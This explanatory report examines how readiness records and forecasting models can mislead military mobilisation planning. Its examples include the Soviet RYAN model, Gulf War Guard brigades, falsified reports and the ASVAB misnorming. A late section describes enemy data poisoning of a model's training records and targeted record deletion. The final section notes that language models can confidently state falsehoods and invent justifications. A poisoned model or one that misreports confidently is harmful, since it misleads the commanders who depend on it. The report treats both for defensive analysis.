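In the early 1980s the Soviet security service, the KGB, and its allies tried to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The effort is usually called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board linked it to a computer model that estimated how strong the Soviet Union was compared with the United States.

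According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

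The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its developers regarded 60 as enough to be safe from an American first strike and 70 as a desirable margin. A score below 40 meant dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

The model's results reportedly went to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words before it, so readers cannot judge where the claim came from. The Board was much more cautious. It called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear", and it found no link to military operational plans and no evidence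 of contingency plans based on the scores. It speculated that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, would have found a number appealing.

A score of this kind is much harder to check than a forecast about mechanics. If a model predicts that 46 people will be deployable, the staff can count them a month later. No event would have revealed whether Soviet power was 45 or 55 per cent of American power, and the answer depended on how much weight somebody had given to currency reserves or to missiles. A programmer could have lowered the score from 45 to 40, a fall of only about 11 per cent, by changing the weights, even if Soviet missiles were as ready as before.

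Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for 12 years to have the Board's review released, says the review shows that the war scare was real. A history on the CIA's website argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's data as a warning that would let them strike first. Some writers have gone further. Steve Blank, cited in War on the Rocks (2021), blames computer models for bringing the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war.

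Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), rejects this account. Using East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, he argues that RYAN was still a research project during Able Archer. Soviet and East German officials disagreed about which signs of an attack to include. Proposed indicators included troop movements, full car parks at government buildings and the mass slaughter of livestock, and the list of 292 was not final until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about the project "have yet to be taken".

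Miles also found plenty of distrust. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Soviet party official, pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for nuclear attacks, and thought the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of its own computers. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a waste of time. Their distrust looks more like algorithm aversion, or justified scepticism, than automation bias.

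The Board described a model with 40,000 items that was running in 1979, while Miles describes an unfinished warning system with a few hundred indicators. They may be describing different parts of the same effort. Miles has better evidence of what officials were saying to one another in 1983, since he quotes their records, whereas the Board relied on American intelligence and interviews with American and British officials. His archives also have gaps, because the KGB's own files remain largely closed. Nobody has produced a document showing that a score from the model caused a Soviet alert or a decision to prepare an attack. RYAN shows that a government tried to express its own vulnerability as a number, but it is poor evidence that such a number nearly started a war.

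### Why a call-up is hard to take back

A wrong estimate is much harder to correct after the state has acted on it. By the time the staff discover that the transport battalion was not needed, its drivers have left their civilian jobs and used some of their legally limited days of service. A neighbouring battalion may have given up its mechanics, and aircraft assigned to this force are unavailable to another. After Nifty Nugget, Pentagon officials admitted that nobody seemed to know what a rapid draft or reserve call-up would do to the labour market and vital industries, so they could hardly have known the effects of reversing one. Ministers who have told the public that the danger is serious may also hesitate to announce that a database was wrong.

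Calling up units in stages makes it easier to stop. It does not stop a foreign government from seeing the first stage.

When a readiness estimate leads a commander to mobilise, an adversary sees the trains and full barracks but doesn't know about the estimate. Soviet intelligence looked for such signs, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board lists Western mobilisation plans among the things KGB officers were ordered to find. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, officers abroad watched American military and civilian sites for evidence of mobilisation until his funeral was over. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders feared a first strike, perhaps one that began under cover of a routine exercise.

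The Soviet Union was also sending ambiguous signals. It recalled reservists, lengthened military service and abolished many draft deferments. The army also stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. A government might do all this because it feared an attack or because it was planning one. In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet leaders perceived no genuine danger of imminent war, and treated their claims to the contrary as propaganda. The Board thought this far too confident. The episode suggests that adversaries do not always read a call-up as preparation for war, and may fail to take it seriously, depending on what they already believe.

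During Able Archer, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising American readiness to match. Software that recommended matching every alert would have given the opposite advice. The Board thought the officers involved had made the right choice "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Miles considers the danger exaggerated, since East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Even on his account, Perroots lost nothing by waiting.

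The threshold formula can include this risk. Let e be the amount by which a call-up raises the chance of war, and W the loss from that war. The commander should then activate the battalion only if p × L > C + e × W. If e is just 0.01 and W is 200, the right side rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30. A true shortfall risk of 0.15 would no longer justify the call-up. If the call-up would instead deter an attack, e is negative and the threshold falls, which is why governments sometimes mobilise to prevent a war.

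Nobody can estimate e with much confidence. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which there are no accurate models and little direct data. A logistics tool that estimates p does not estimate e, so the commander and the ministers have to judge e themselves.

The adversary's response to a mobilisation becomes data for the next estimate. For example, a government might call up reservists because its software has overstated the danger, and a neighbouring state might see this and move two divisions to the border. The software would then return a higher estimate, which would seem to confirm the first one. The higher estimate may be correct by this point, because the call-up prompted the neighbour to move its troops.

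## How trustworthy are the readiness data that the tools learn from?

The forecast for the transport battalion was too high because no clerk had recorded that four certificates had lapsed. A more capable model would have made the same mistake from the same records. Bad records do more lasting damage when developers train a model on them, because the errors then affect every forecast the model makes.

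A developer who wants to forecast training grades will probably start with past reports, since there are thousands of them. The developer then adjusts the model until its outputs match the reported grades. Suppose battalions of a certain type have 66 per cent of their crews ready, which is T-3, but report 74 per cent, which is T-2. The model will learn to predict 74 per cent. It will also do well when the developer tests it on the next quarter's reports, because those battalions will again report about 74 per cent.

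A reported figure can be written as R = T + b + e, where T is the true figure, b is the usual overstatement and e is a random error. Training on more reports averages out e, which is positive about as often as it is negative, but does not reduce b. The model therefore gets better at predicting reported figures without getting better at predicting actual readiness.

Some tools avoid part of this problem. The Navy's deployability model learned from the results of individual health assessments, and a maintenance model can learn from parts that broke. A C-level can be checked against a comparable result only if somebody tests the unit.

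Readiness records, like call-up registers, go wrong in several ways. An entry may be out of date. It may be missing, so that the software has to guess or treat the blank as a "no". A commander may have raised a grade on judgement, which puts an opinion in the same column as counts. Staff may also have falsely reported a task as done to avoid getting into trouble. A date on each entry helps with outdated records, and a separate column for upgrades keeps opinions apart from counts. False reports are harder to deal with because their authors want them to look true.

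The best-documented cases come from the United States between the 1970s and the 2010s, and none of them involved AI.

### The National Guard brigades of 1990–91

In November and December 1990 the Pentagon called up three Army National Guard combat brigades for the Gulf War. Each had about 4,000 part-time soldiers and was meant to complete a regular division that was one brigade short. None of the three ever went to the Gulf, and the Army sent regular brigades in their place. GAO's *National Guard* (1991) compared the brigades' peacetime reports with what trainers found after the call-up, drawing on visits to all three brigades and data that the Army's inspectors had collected.

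Of three brigades, one reported C-2 for training, and its commander estimated that it needed 28 days to become fully trained. The other two reported C-3, with estimates of 40 days. Within two weeks, all three commanders had changed their ratings. The C-2 brigade dropped to C-3, one of the C-3 brigades rose to C-2, and the other moved to C-5 because it was changing equipment.

The regular officers in charge of training the brigades trusted neither the old grades nor the new ones. They made their own assessments, drawing heavily on exercises that some of the Guard units had completed earlier that year at the National Training Center in California. Their training plans ran from 91 to 135 days, more than three times the commanders' estimates.

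The Army declared one brigade, the 48th Infantry, ready 90 days after its call-up. It did not decide whether the other two were ready, although one of them had finished its training. The case is strong evidence that 28 and 40 days were too low, but weak evidence of how many days were needed, because the Army had set no criteria for declaring a brigade ready and had committed more than 4,000 regular personnel to training the 48th.

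Some of the peacetime records were accurate but measured the wrong thing. Crews in one brigade knew where the targets would be because they had often used the same outdated firing range, so their scores partly measured memory. Civilian state employees maintained most of the Guard's tanks and other tracked vehicles in peacetime, and an R-level based on those vehicles would have reflected the civilians' work. Once called up, the soldiers had to do the repairs themselves. At the National Training Center, one brigade kept only about half of its tracked vehicles running, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for regular units.

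Other records were old. The Guard's personnel system was mostly manual, and its mobilisation data were often 60 to 120 days out of date. When the brigades tried to fill gaps by moving people between crews, they could not do it properly because they did not know whom they had.

The dental records show what missing data can do. When the brigades reported for duty, Army rules barred about a third of the soldiers, more than 4,000 people, from deploying because of their teeth or their dental paperwork. The proportion was 31 per cent in both the 155th Armor Brigade and the 256th Infantry Brigade, but the reasons were very different:

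| Brigade | Needed dental treatment | Incomplete records or examination needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155th Armor | 1,200 | 250 | 1,450 |
| 256th Infantry | 661 | 739 | 1,400 |

A general could waive the rule against deploying a soldier with a bad tooth, but nobody could waive it for a soldier with a missing X-ray. A model that learned only from a column marked "not deployable" would treat the two soldiers alike, although the first needs a dentist and the second may only need somebody to search the files.

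The Pentagon mostly accepted these findings but thought that GAO had overstated the effect of the problems. It pointed out that 297 Army National Guard units went to the Gulf region, and that battalions left an average of 33 days after their call-up. This suggests that the reports misled planners most about large combat formations, which have to coordinate thousands of people, though a quick departure does not prove that a unit's reports were accurate. The dispute was still going on years later, when GAO's *National Guard* (1998) summarised the case for Congress and officials of the National Guard Bureau objected that the summary was not a complete and accurate picture of the brigades' readiness.

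Support units also had unreliable readiness data. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that the Army used incomplete and outdated personnel records to choose doctors and nurses for active units. Many of those due to deploy did not, and the units' peacetime status reports had not adequately reflected this problem.

Analysts later tried to forecast how long such brigades would need before they could deploy. GAO's 1995 follow-up, *Army National Guard*, reports that their initial models gave estimates of 68 to 110 days, assuming that peacetime training would improve roughly as planned. One model that allowed for the plan to fail gave as many as 154 days. A planner who used the lowest estimate would have been relying on training that the brigades had not yet done.

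### Reporting the impossible

The Guard commanders may simply have been too optimistic, but *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) is about officers who knowingly send false reports. Wong and Gerras were both professors at the U.S. Army War College and former Army officers.

A War College study in 2002 found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a company that did nothing else could complete only 86 per cent of it. In 2012 Army inspectors visited 16 locations where companies were going through the Army's deployment cycle and found none where the companies could complete every mandatory task. If units that lack time for all their mandatory training report full compliance, some of the reports must be false.

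To find out what officers did about this, Wong and Gerras talked to "scores of officers" and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many participants at first denied ever sending a false report, but began to describe exceptions after about 20 minutes. One captain recalled that a nine-man squad would choose its cleverest member to take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were working, while expecting them all to break down if the unit was ordered to move.

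Deployed American officers graded the readiness of the partner forces they worked with. According to one colonel, the grades fell when a new American unit arrived and rose as it prepared to leave. A model trained on those grades could accurately predict the next rise from the American rotation calendar, even if the partner force had not changed.

The study cannot be used to estimate, even roughly, what share of reports is false, because Wong and Gerras do not give the number of participants or explain how they chose them, and they did not check the participants' stories against the records. Most of their examples concern compliance paperwork rather than C-levels. Officers also said they took care over reports that mattered, such as requests to evacuate casualties, and relaxed their standards for forms they thought nobody used.

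If officers report more accurately when they think a report matters, a C-level (a unit's overall readiness rating) used to decide whether the unit goes to war may be more reliable than a certificate for an online course. But the officers disagreed about which reports mattered. One captain admitted to falsifying the distance from an explosion in a brain-injury report so that a lieutenant would not be evacuated in the middle of a handover. The captain had a serious reason, since the platoon would have lost its leader, but a medical model trained on that report would still have learned from a false distance.

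Pentagon staff told Wong and Gerras that they knew the compliance data were inaccurate and that senior leaders took the data "with a grain of salt". People who have worked in units can discount the figures because they remember the reports they used to send. Nobody records how much they discount each figure, so a model trained on the database learns from the unadjusted figures.

### The enlistment test that was too easy

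Honest staff can also produce wrong figures if they are given a faulty scale. From January 1976 all the American services used the same examination, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), to decide who could enlist. Psychologists use a table to convert a raw score into a percentile, which shows how the applicant compares with a reference population. They can build the table by giving the new test and an older one to the same people. If people at the 31st percentile on the old test typically answer 45 questions correctly on the new one, 45 correct answers becomes the 31st percentile. If the table wrongly puts the 31st percentile at 40 correct answers, weaker applicants will pass when the cutoff is set at that percentile.

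That is roughly what happened. The main account is *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) 1974-1980* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980). Past and present members of the committee responsible for the test wrote it in about a week, partly from memory. It is unusually frank, but they were describing their own mistakes.

The Pentagon wanted the test by September 1975, but delays in preparing the questions left little time to build the table. In October researchers tested recruits at Navy and Air Force training centres and weaker applicants at enlistment stations, and compared the new test with a different older one in each setting. They analysed the results under what the committee called "severe time pressures". Angrist (1993), in *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination*, adds that nobody initially tried to match the new scale accurately to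 the Second World War population used for earlier tests.

The first warning came within months, in April 1976, when the committee discussed a rise in the number of recruits with high scores. It suspected either that applicants had seen the questions in advance or that the table was wrong. It took no immediate action on one of the warning signs because the share of low scorers had not risen. But that share came from the same table, so if the table was turning poor scores into average ones, the reported share of low scorers could have stayed the same or even fallen.

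In a better check, the Marine Corps gave 3,300 recruits both the new test and one from 1958, and reported in July that the new table was too generous at every level. The committee compared this result with enlistment figures from all the services, which seemed to show a problem only at the highest levels, and corrected mainly those. Fischl and colleagues ask whether the services' need for recruits influenced the decision, since a full correction would have disqualified more applicants.

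In 1979 two studies by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation, found that the scale was still too easy, and others then confirmed this. The services adopted a corrected scale in October 1980, four and a half years after the first warning. By then they had recruited about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible, according to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*. Angrist cites an estimate that 25.6 per cent of all men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980, and 41 per cent of the black men, would not have qualified under the traditional standard.

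These recruits were not necessarily bad at their jobs. A pass mark is partly a policy choice, and Angrist notes that the services have often changed theirs to suit the supply of recruits and the demand for them. The damage to the data is clearer, because a model trained on recruits from 1977 would have misjudged those from 1981. By 1981 the same percentile stood for greater ability.

### Can software find the errors itself?

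AI could certainly detect some inconsistent reports before anybody relied on them. Software could check the transport battalion's 47 qualified specialists against a database of certificates and list the four whose certificates had lapsed. It could also flag nine online courses that a squad completed on one computer in one afternoon, or a rating that always rises in the month before a handover. In 1990–91, supply staff in the 48th Infantry Brigade ordered parts for the older M-60 tank although the brigade had M-1s. A simple rule could have stopped that order without any AI.

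Statistics can expose deliberate cheating too. Sims, the CNA analyst who investigated the enlistment test, found that some recruiters were coaching applicants. He developed a method for identifying them, and CNA says the Marine Corps then eliminated the problem.

These checks compare one piece of data with another, so they work badly when both contain the same error. Suppose a check misses 20 per cent of false reports. If a second check is equally good and independent of the first, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the second check relies on the same source as the first, it may miss the same reports, and the software would then still miss 20 per cent however many such checks it ran.

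Before the Gulf War, the Army had two assessments of each Guard brigade, one from its commander and one from regular Army observers who watched its two weeks of annual training. The observers saw only part of that training, which was often unrealistic, and GAO noted that their evaluation might be the only outside information a commander had when completing the readiness report. The two assessments could easily agree because the commander's drew on the observers'. Similarly, the enlistment committee had figures from several services, but they all used the same table.

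People can also adapt to the checks. Once a squad knows that nine certificates in an afternoon will attract attention, it can spread them over two weeks.

In both cases, a new measurement revealed what the existing records had not shown. The Marine Corps retested its recruits on an older scale, and the Army's trainers used the results of demanding exercises. GAO's *Improving The Effectiveness Of Joint Military Exercises* (1979) calls exercises the best way, short of war, to test whether forces can perform their missions. It also found that many were not realistic enough and that some problems recurred from one exercise to the next. New measurements can also require many people, as training the three Guard brigades took nearly 9,000 regular personnel.

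Developers would need to test only a sample of units, however. If inspectors visited 100 battalions chosen at random from a large force and found that 30 had overstated their training grades, the proportion across the whole force would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent. The developers could then correct their average forecast and widen its margin of error, though the inspectors would not know which of the uninspected battalions had overstated their grades. Wong and Gerras also suggest sampling and audits, to replace some of the many signatures the Army demands from its officers.

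Such a comparison would have to come from inside the Pentagon, or from auditors with access to its secrets. Hull notes that this secrecy can impede research on the subject. The gap between reports and performance may have narrowed, since the Guard evidence is 35 years old and the rules on upgrades are now stricter. But RAND found in 2025 that the Pentagon was unsure of the quality of its own readiness data, which is a reason not to assume that the gap has narrowed.

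## Why can an accurate model still mislead in a mobilisation?

Suppose auditors have corrected every error in the transport battalion's records, and a model trained on such records has forecast the battalion's strength well for five years. The model has learned to predict who will miss a training weekend, get hurt on an exercise or leave when a contract ends. In a mass call-up, the staff need to know who will report within days for a war, but nobody in the training data has had to do that.

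The evidence on how models perform after such a change comes mostly from hospitals, shops and sports medicine, along with an injury model for U.S. Army recruits. The figures on reserve turnout come from real call-ups and exercises but do not involve AI.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift, the gap between training conditions and real use, has two well-studied forms, which a hospital study, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), calls covariate shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the mix of people changes, but people with the same recorded characteristics are still as likely as before to have a given outcome. In concept shift, people with the same characteristics start to behave differently, so the probability of the outcome changes.

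In a mass call-up, a model would probably face both a new population and gaps in the recorded outcomes. Exercises may mostly involve people in their twenties, whereas a mass call-up also reaches 50-year-olds who last wore a uniform decades ago. A model trained on data from enough 50-year-olds can handle that difference, but the data will often include very few, because an army only learns whether reservists report if it summons them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a way to estimate a model's error on a new population when earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. On intensive care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that addressed only one of the two problems. However, no adjustment can supply outcomes for a kind of person the army has never summoned.

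Concept shift is harder to deal with. Israel extended its conscripts' service by emergency law during the war that began in October 2023. A retention model trained before the war would have predicted that many of them would leave on dates when the law no longer allowed it. In a civilian case, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a large American online retailer whose model predicted which customers would leave. Some kinds of behaviour that had indicated a customer was likely to leave came to indicate the opposite. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models that successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020.

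More data would help if it came from mobilisations, but large mobilisations are rare. The United States mobilised more than 900,000 National Guard members for deployments between 2001 and 2019, according to *Understanding the impact of the unique stressors of National Guard service*, but the average was only about 47,000 a year. Israel called up about 318,000 people in the first ten months of its war, which the State Comptroller of Israel (2025) describes as the highest number in many years.

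Exercises are more frequent than mobilisations. In Estonia, 70 per cent of the roughly 5,000 reservists called to the 2025 Spring Storm exercise attended, according to ERR News' *Nearly 9,000 reservists called up for large-scale Exercise Spring Storm 2026* (2026). In a snap exercise called Okas, the figure was 65 per cent of 2,861 people, who included Defence League volunteers according to ERR News' *Gallery*. A war might raise turnout because people want to defend their country, or lower it because they are afraid or have to get their children to safety. In Israel, turnout was 120 per cent on 7 October 2023, which implies that people came without a summons, and less than half that after almost two years of war, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF to draw down reserve deployments by 30% amid soaring fatigue*. A model trained on data from either period would have predicted turnout in the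 other badly.

Developers may also have good reasons to remove the data most useful for mobilisation planning. *Model for Musculoskeletal Injury Risk Factors Among US Army Basic Combat Trainees* (Foulis, Proctor and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,988 recruits who enrolled between 2017 and 2023. It excluded people who trained during the COVID-19 lockdown because their training was not comparable. Excluding them makes sense for predicting injuries in a normal year, but the lockdown was probably the closest thing to a national emergency in the study period.

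A model that scores well in testing may still perform worse on new people. *Predictive accuracy of machine learning and markerless gait analysis for return-to-sport*, a review of models for injured athletes, found only one study that had tested its algorithm on a completely new group. The AUC was 0.94 on the original data and lower on the new group. The review also found accuracy of 0.91 when the same person's recordings could appear in both the training and test data, but only 0.66 to 0.73 when models were tested on people who were not in the training data. A readiness model's test score could be inflated in the same way if a soldier's January report is in the training data and the February report is in the test data.

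Software can detect that the people in a call-up differ from those in the training data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting such a shift does not show how much it has harmed the model. The outcomes that would show this come late, and in a mobilisation they are known only once people report or fail to report. Correcting for the shift is harder still. The hospital study cites earlier research in which several leading methods did not improve predictions of deaths when a model moved between hospitals.

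### Why a 90 per cent accurate screen flags so many fit people

A model can also mislead even when conditions have not changed. Suppose a state calls up 100,000 reservists, 10 per cent of whom are medically unfit, and a screening model correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the fit and the unfit.

| | Unfit | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfit | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Cleared as fit | 1,000 | 81,000 | 82,000 |
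| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Half the people it flags are fit. There are nine times as many fit people as unfit people, so a 10 per cent error rate among the fit produces as many flags as a 90 per cent success rate among the unfit. If b is the share who are unfit (the base rate), s the share of unfit people the model catches and c the share of fit people it clears, the chance that a flagged person is unfit is

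s × b ÷ [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)],

which here is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent.

Whether this is good enough depends on how the staff use the flags. If doctors can examine 1,000 people a day, examining only the flagged people takes 18 days instead of 100 and finds 90 per cent of the unfit. If the staff instead send every flagged person home without an examination, the army loses 9,000 fit reservists. And if nobody examines the people the model cleared, 1,000 unfit people go to their units. That is one in 82 of those cleared, so a transport battalion of 500 would receive about six. In this example, two more mechanics would be enough to raise the battalion's grade.

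The base rate can change while the model stays equally accurate. Suppose 6 per cent of younger reservists and 26 per cent of older ones are unfit. If 80 per cent of those called up are younger, the overall rate is the 10 per cent above. If the state instead calls up 50,000 of each, it rises to 16 per cent. The same screen, still 90 per cent accurate, then flags 14,400 unfit and 8,400 fit people, so doctors have 22,800 people to examine. It also misses 1,600 unfit people instead of 1,000.

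The Army injury model shows how much the base rate matters. About half the recruits had a musculoskeletal injury during basic training or the six weeks after it. With the cut-off set between green and amber, the model flagged 66 per cent of the recruits who were injured and correctly cleared 65 per cent of those who were not. Of the recruits it flagged, 65 per cent were injured. If only 10 per cent of a group were going to be injured, a model with the same rates would be right about only 17 per cent of those it flagged. An officer who had learned to trust an amber rating in basic training would therefore be wrong to trust it as much in a fitter unit with fewer injuries.

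### Why reservists may fail to report together

Staffs usually need to know how many people will come, rather than which ones. Suppose a unit calls 600 reservists and each has a 0.9 chance of reporting, so it expects 540. If they act independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from 540, is

√(600 × 0.9 × 0.1) = √54 ≈ 7.

Fewer than 500 would then be almost impossible, with a chance of less than one in a million.

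Reservists are unlikely to act independently. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the 54 under the square root grows by a factor of 1 + 599ρ. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies it by about 31 and raises the standard deviation to about 41. The expected turnout is still 540, but 500 is now about one standard deviation below that. Under a normal approximation, the chance that fewer than 500 report is roughly one in six.

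A correlation as low as 0.05 can reflect an occasional large drop in turnout. It is about what results if 92 per cent of the reservists report on nine occasions out of ten, and 70 per cent on the tenth, when the trains are not running. Turnout is then around 550 on most occasions and around 420 on the tenth. The chance of fewer than 500 reporting is one in ten in this example rather than one in six, so the exact figure depends on the kind of disruption, but both are far higher than one in a million.

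The model may be perfectly calibrated, so that over many call-ups 90 per cent of the people given a 0.9 chance of reporting do report. A planner who adds up the individual forecasts will then get the right average turnout, but the total does not show how far turnout could fall below that average in a single call-up.

Calling more people does not solve the problem either. With 60,000 reservists, the standard deviation would be about 73 if they were independent, but about 4,000 if there were a correlation of 0.05 across all of them. A correlation that strong is less plausible for a whole country, because a blocked bridge affects only one town, but a fuel shortage or a telephone network failure could affect nearly everybody.

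The same mathematics limits what developers can learn from one mobilisation. At a correlation of 0.05, the turnout of 600 people gives as much information about the long-run average as that of 19 independent people, and the turnout of 318,000 gives only as much as that of 20. A single call-up provides hundreds of thousands of personal records but only one observation of the weather, the railways and the public mood. The Times of Israel attributes the fall in Israeli turnout to fatigue, money trouble, anger over draft exemptions for ultra-Orthodox men and loss of faith in the government, all of which affected many reservists at once.

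Civilian jobs can also keep many reservists away at once. When Britain mobilised reservists for the pandemic in 2020, it excluded those who worked in the National Health Service or were key workers in the police, the food supply chain, local councils or the defence industry, according to the defence publisher Janes. If 90 of the 600 reservists have such jobs, a single government decision to exempt them all would cut the expected turnout from 540 to 459, and planners could not have predicted that from the 90 reservists' health or attendance records.

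Planners do not always know who has these jobs. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that no records existed of how many health workers were also reservists, because reservists did not usually have to report their civilian employment until they were called out (Hansard, 2002). For *Personelle Resilienz im Bevölkerungsschutz*, Meyer, Benesch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12,804 civil-protection volunteers, such as volunteer firefighters, in Bavaria, Germany. A third served in another civil-protection organisation as well, 38 per cent had jobs in critical infrastructure and 3 per cent were also army reservists. Meyer and colleagues presume that planning systems count some of these people more than once. Only about 3 per cent of Bavaria's volunteers took part, so the percentages may not hold for the rest.

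Members of the German parliament asked the government whether planners count volunteers with several roles once or more than once. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Heranziehung ehrenamtlicher Kräfte des Katastrophenschutzes im Rahmen des Operationsplans Deutschland* (2026), the government replied that it does not comment on matters for which the federal states are responsible. In a lobbying statement, *Stärkung der Reserve darf nicht zulasten der Einsatzfähigkeit des zivilen Bevölkerungsschutzes erfolgen* (2026), the air-rescue operator ADAC Luftrettung asks the state to classify, in peacetime and before any mobilisation, essential rescue staff as indispensable. This would make the reserve smaller on paper but make it easier to forecast how many reservists would turn up.

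### When a forecast changes the outcome

Commanders use forecasts to decide whom to train and promote, and those decisions affect whether the forecasts come true. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a distribution shift that the model itself causes.

Suppose 100 soldiers are equally capable of becoming mechanics. A model scores 50 of them slightly higher, perhaps because they live closer to the base, and the battalion sends those 50 on a course. If 80 per cent of those on the course qualify and 20 per cent of the others qualify by another route, the records will show 40 new mechanics among the high scorers and 10 among the low scorers. The model's AUC would be 0.80, which looks respectable, although the score did not measure the soldiers' ability to become mechanics. A model retrained on these records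 would favour the same people even more strongly. In a mobilisation, the battalion would be short of mechanics it could have trained from among the low scorers.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop. The effect may be more serious in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that advises against a scarce form of life support for patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. Stem-cell transplant patients fall into this group and no longer receive the treatment, so more of them die, which seems to confirm the model's prediction. If the treatment later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show it.

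Feedback can also make a useful model appear inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts in autumn that a transport battalion will be four mechanics short by spring. The battalion responds by training four more, so the shortage never occurs and the forecast appears wrong. If developers retrain the model without recording that the battalion trained extra mechanics, the model will learn to treat the same warning signs as harmless and may not predict the next shortage.

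The battalion could test whether the scores predict anything by awarding a few course places at random. Commanders may dislike sometimes passing over the soldier they think is best, but the battalion loses little by doing so if the model is no better than chance.

### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 unfit reservists have full military medical records, and the model catches 95 per cent of them, missing 400. The other 2,000 mostly see civilian doctors, so their military records are thin, and the model catches only 70 per cent, missing 600. The overall rate is still 90 per cent, but the fifth with thin records account for 600 of the 1,000 misses. This could matter in the National Guard, whose members often receive disjointed care because their health coverage changes with their duty status. A unit made up mainly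 of people with thin records would receive far more unfit soldiers than the average suggests.

Foulis and colleagues built separate injury models for men and women, and the results show how differently the same colour can work:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were injured | 66% | 40% |
| Green means a predicted risk below | 64% | 41% |
| Share of green recruits who were injured | 53% | 30% |
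| Share of amber and red recruits who were not injured | 25% | 47% |

More than half of the women coded green were injured, so a sergeant who took green to mean "safe" would have been wrong about most of them. Green was more reliable for men, but nearly half of the warnings were false alarms. The researchers had set the boundaries separately for each sex to balance missed injuries against false alarms. This was a reasonable goal, but it did not make the colours mean the same thing for men and women. Many of the injuries were diagnoses of pain, so these figures do not show how many recruits would have been unable to deploy.

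A single boundary would give green the same upper limit of predicted risk for both sexes, but it would flag a much larger share of the women. Flagging may help them if an amber light leads to extra training, but if it counts against soldiers who want a posting, many women who would never have been injured would lose the chance. The Army would have to decide which error matters more for each decision, and the right choice for a training programme may be wrong for a call-up.

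### Deliberate corruption

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are correct, but an enemy has good reason to falsify them and needs to alter very few. If the transport battalion has exactly the 45 qualified specialists it needs for C-2, deleting one person's certificate drops it to C-3, and a planner who filters for C-2 units no longer sees it. An intruder who knew the thresholds could remove 40 such battalions from the list with 40 deletions. Accidental errors in 40 records would do much less damage, because most would affect people whose units would keep the same grade without them.

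An enemy could also tamper with the model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. If the model learned from false records that units with a certain supply code always recover quickly, its forecasts could look normal until planners needed those units. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists poisoned and false data among the weaknesses that the usual tests of military technology do not examine. The paper is about AI in combat systems and argues from general principles rather than from an attack on readiness records. CSET adds that deception can skew commanders' data on both enemy forces and their own.

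A mobilisation would also make tampering harder to notice. Leest and colleagues explain that the same change in a model's inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the systems that prepare the data. If the number of valid certificates fell by 5 per cent on an ordinary day, somebody would investigate. During a call-up of 100,000 people, with clerks entering thousands of new records a day, staff might reasonably attribute the same fall to a change in the population. They would need an untouched copy of the earlier records to check.

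### Fluent answers that are wrong

Language models can introduce errors even when the records and forecasts they draw on are correct. CSET warns that they can confidently present false information and make up justifications for it.

In a readiness report, a small mistake in wording can easily change the meaning. The transport battalion's commander has answered "yes" to hauling flood-relief supplies at home, although the battalion is at C-3 for war. A summary that calls the battalion "fully capable of its assigned mission" is true, but if the model shortens this to "fully capable", a planner may send the battalion to the wrong job. A summary can also drop the condition from a commander's remark that the trucks will be ready "if the parts arrive by the 12th".

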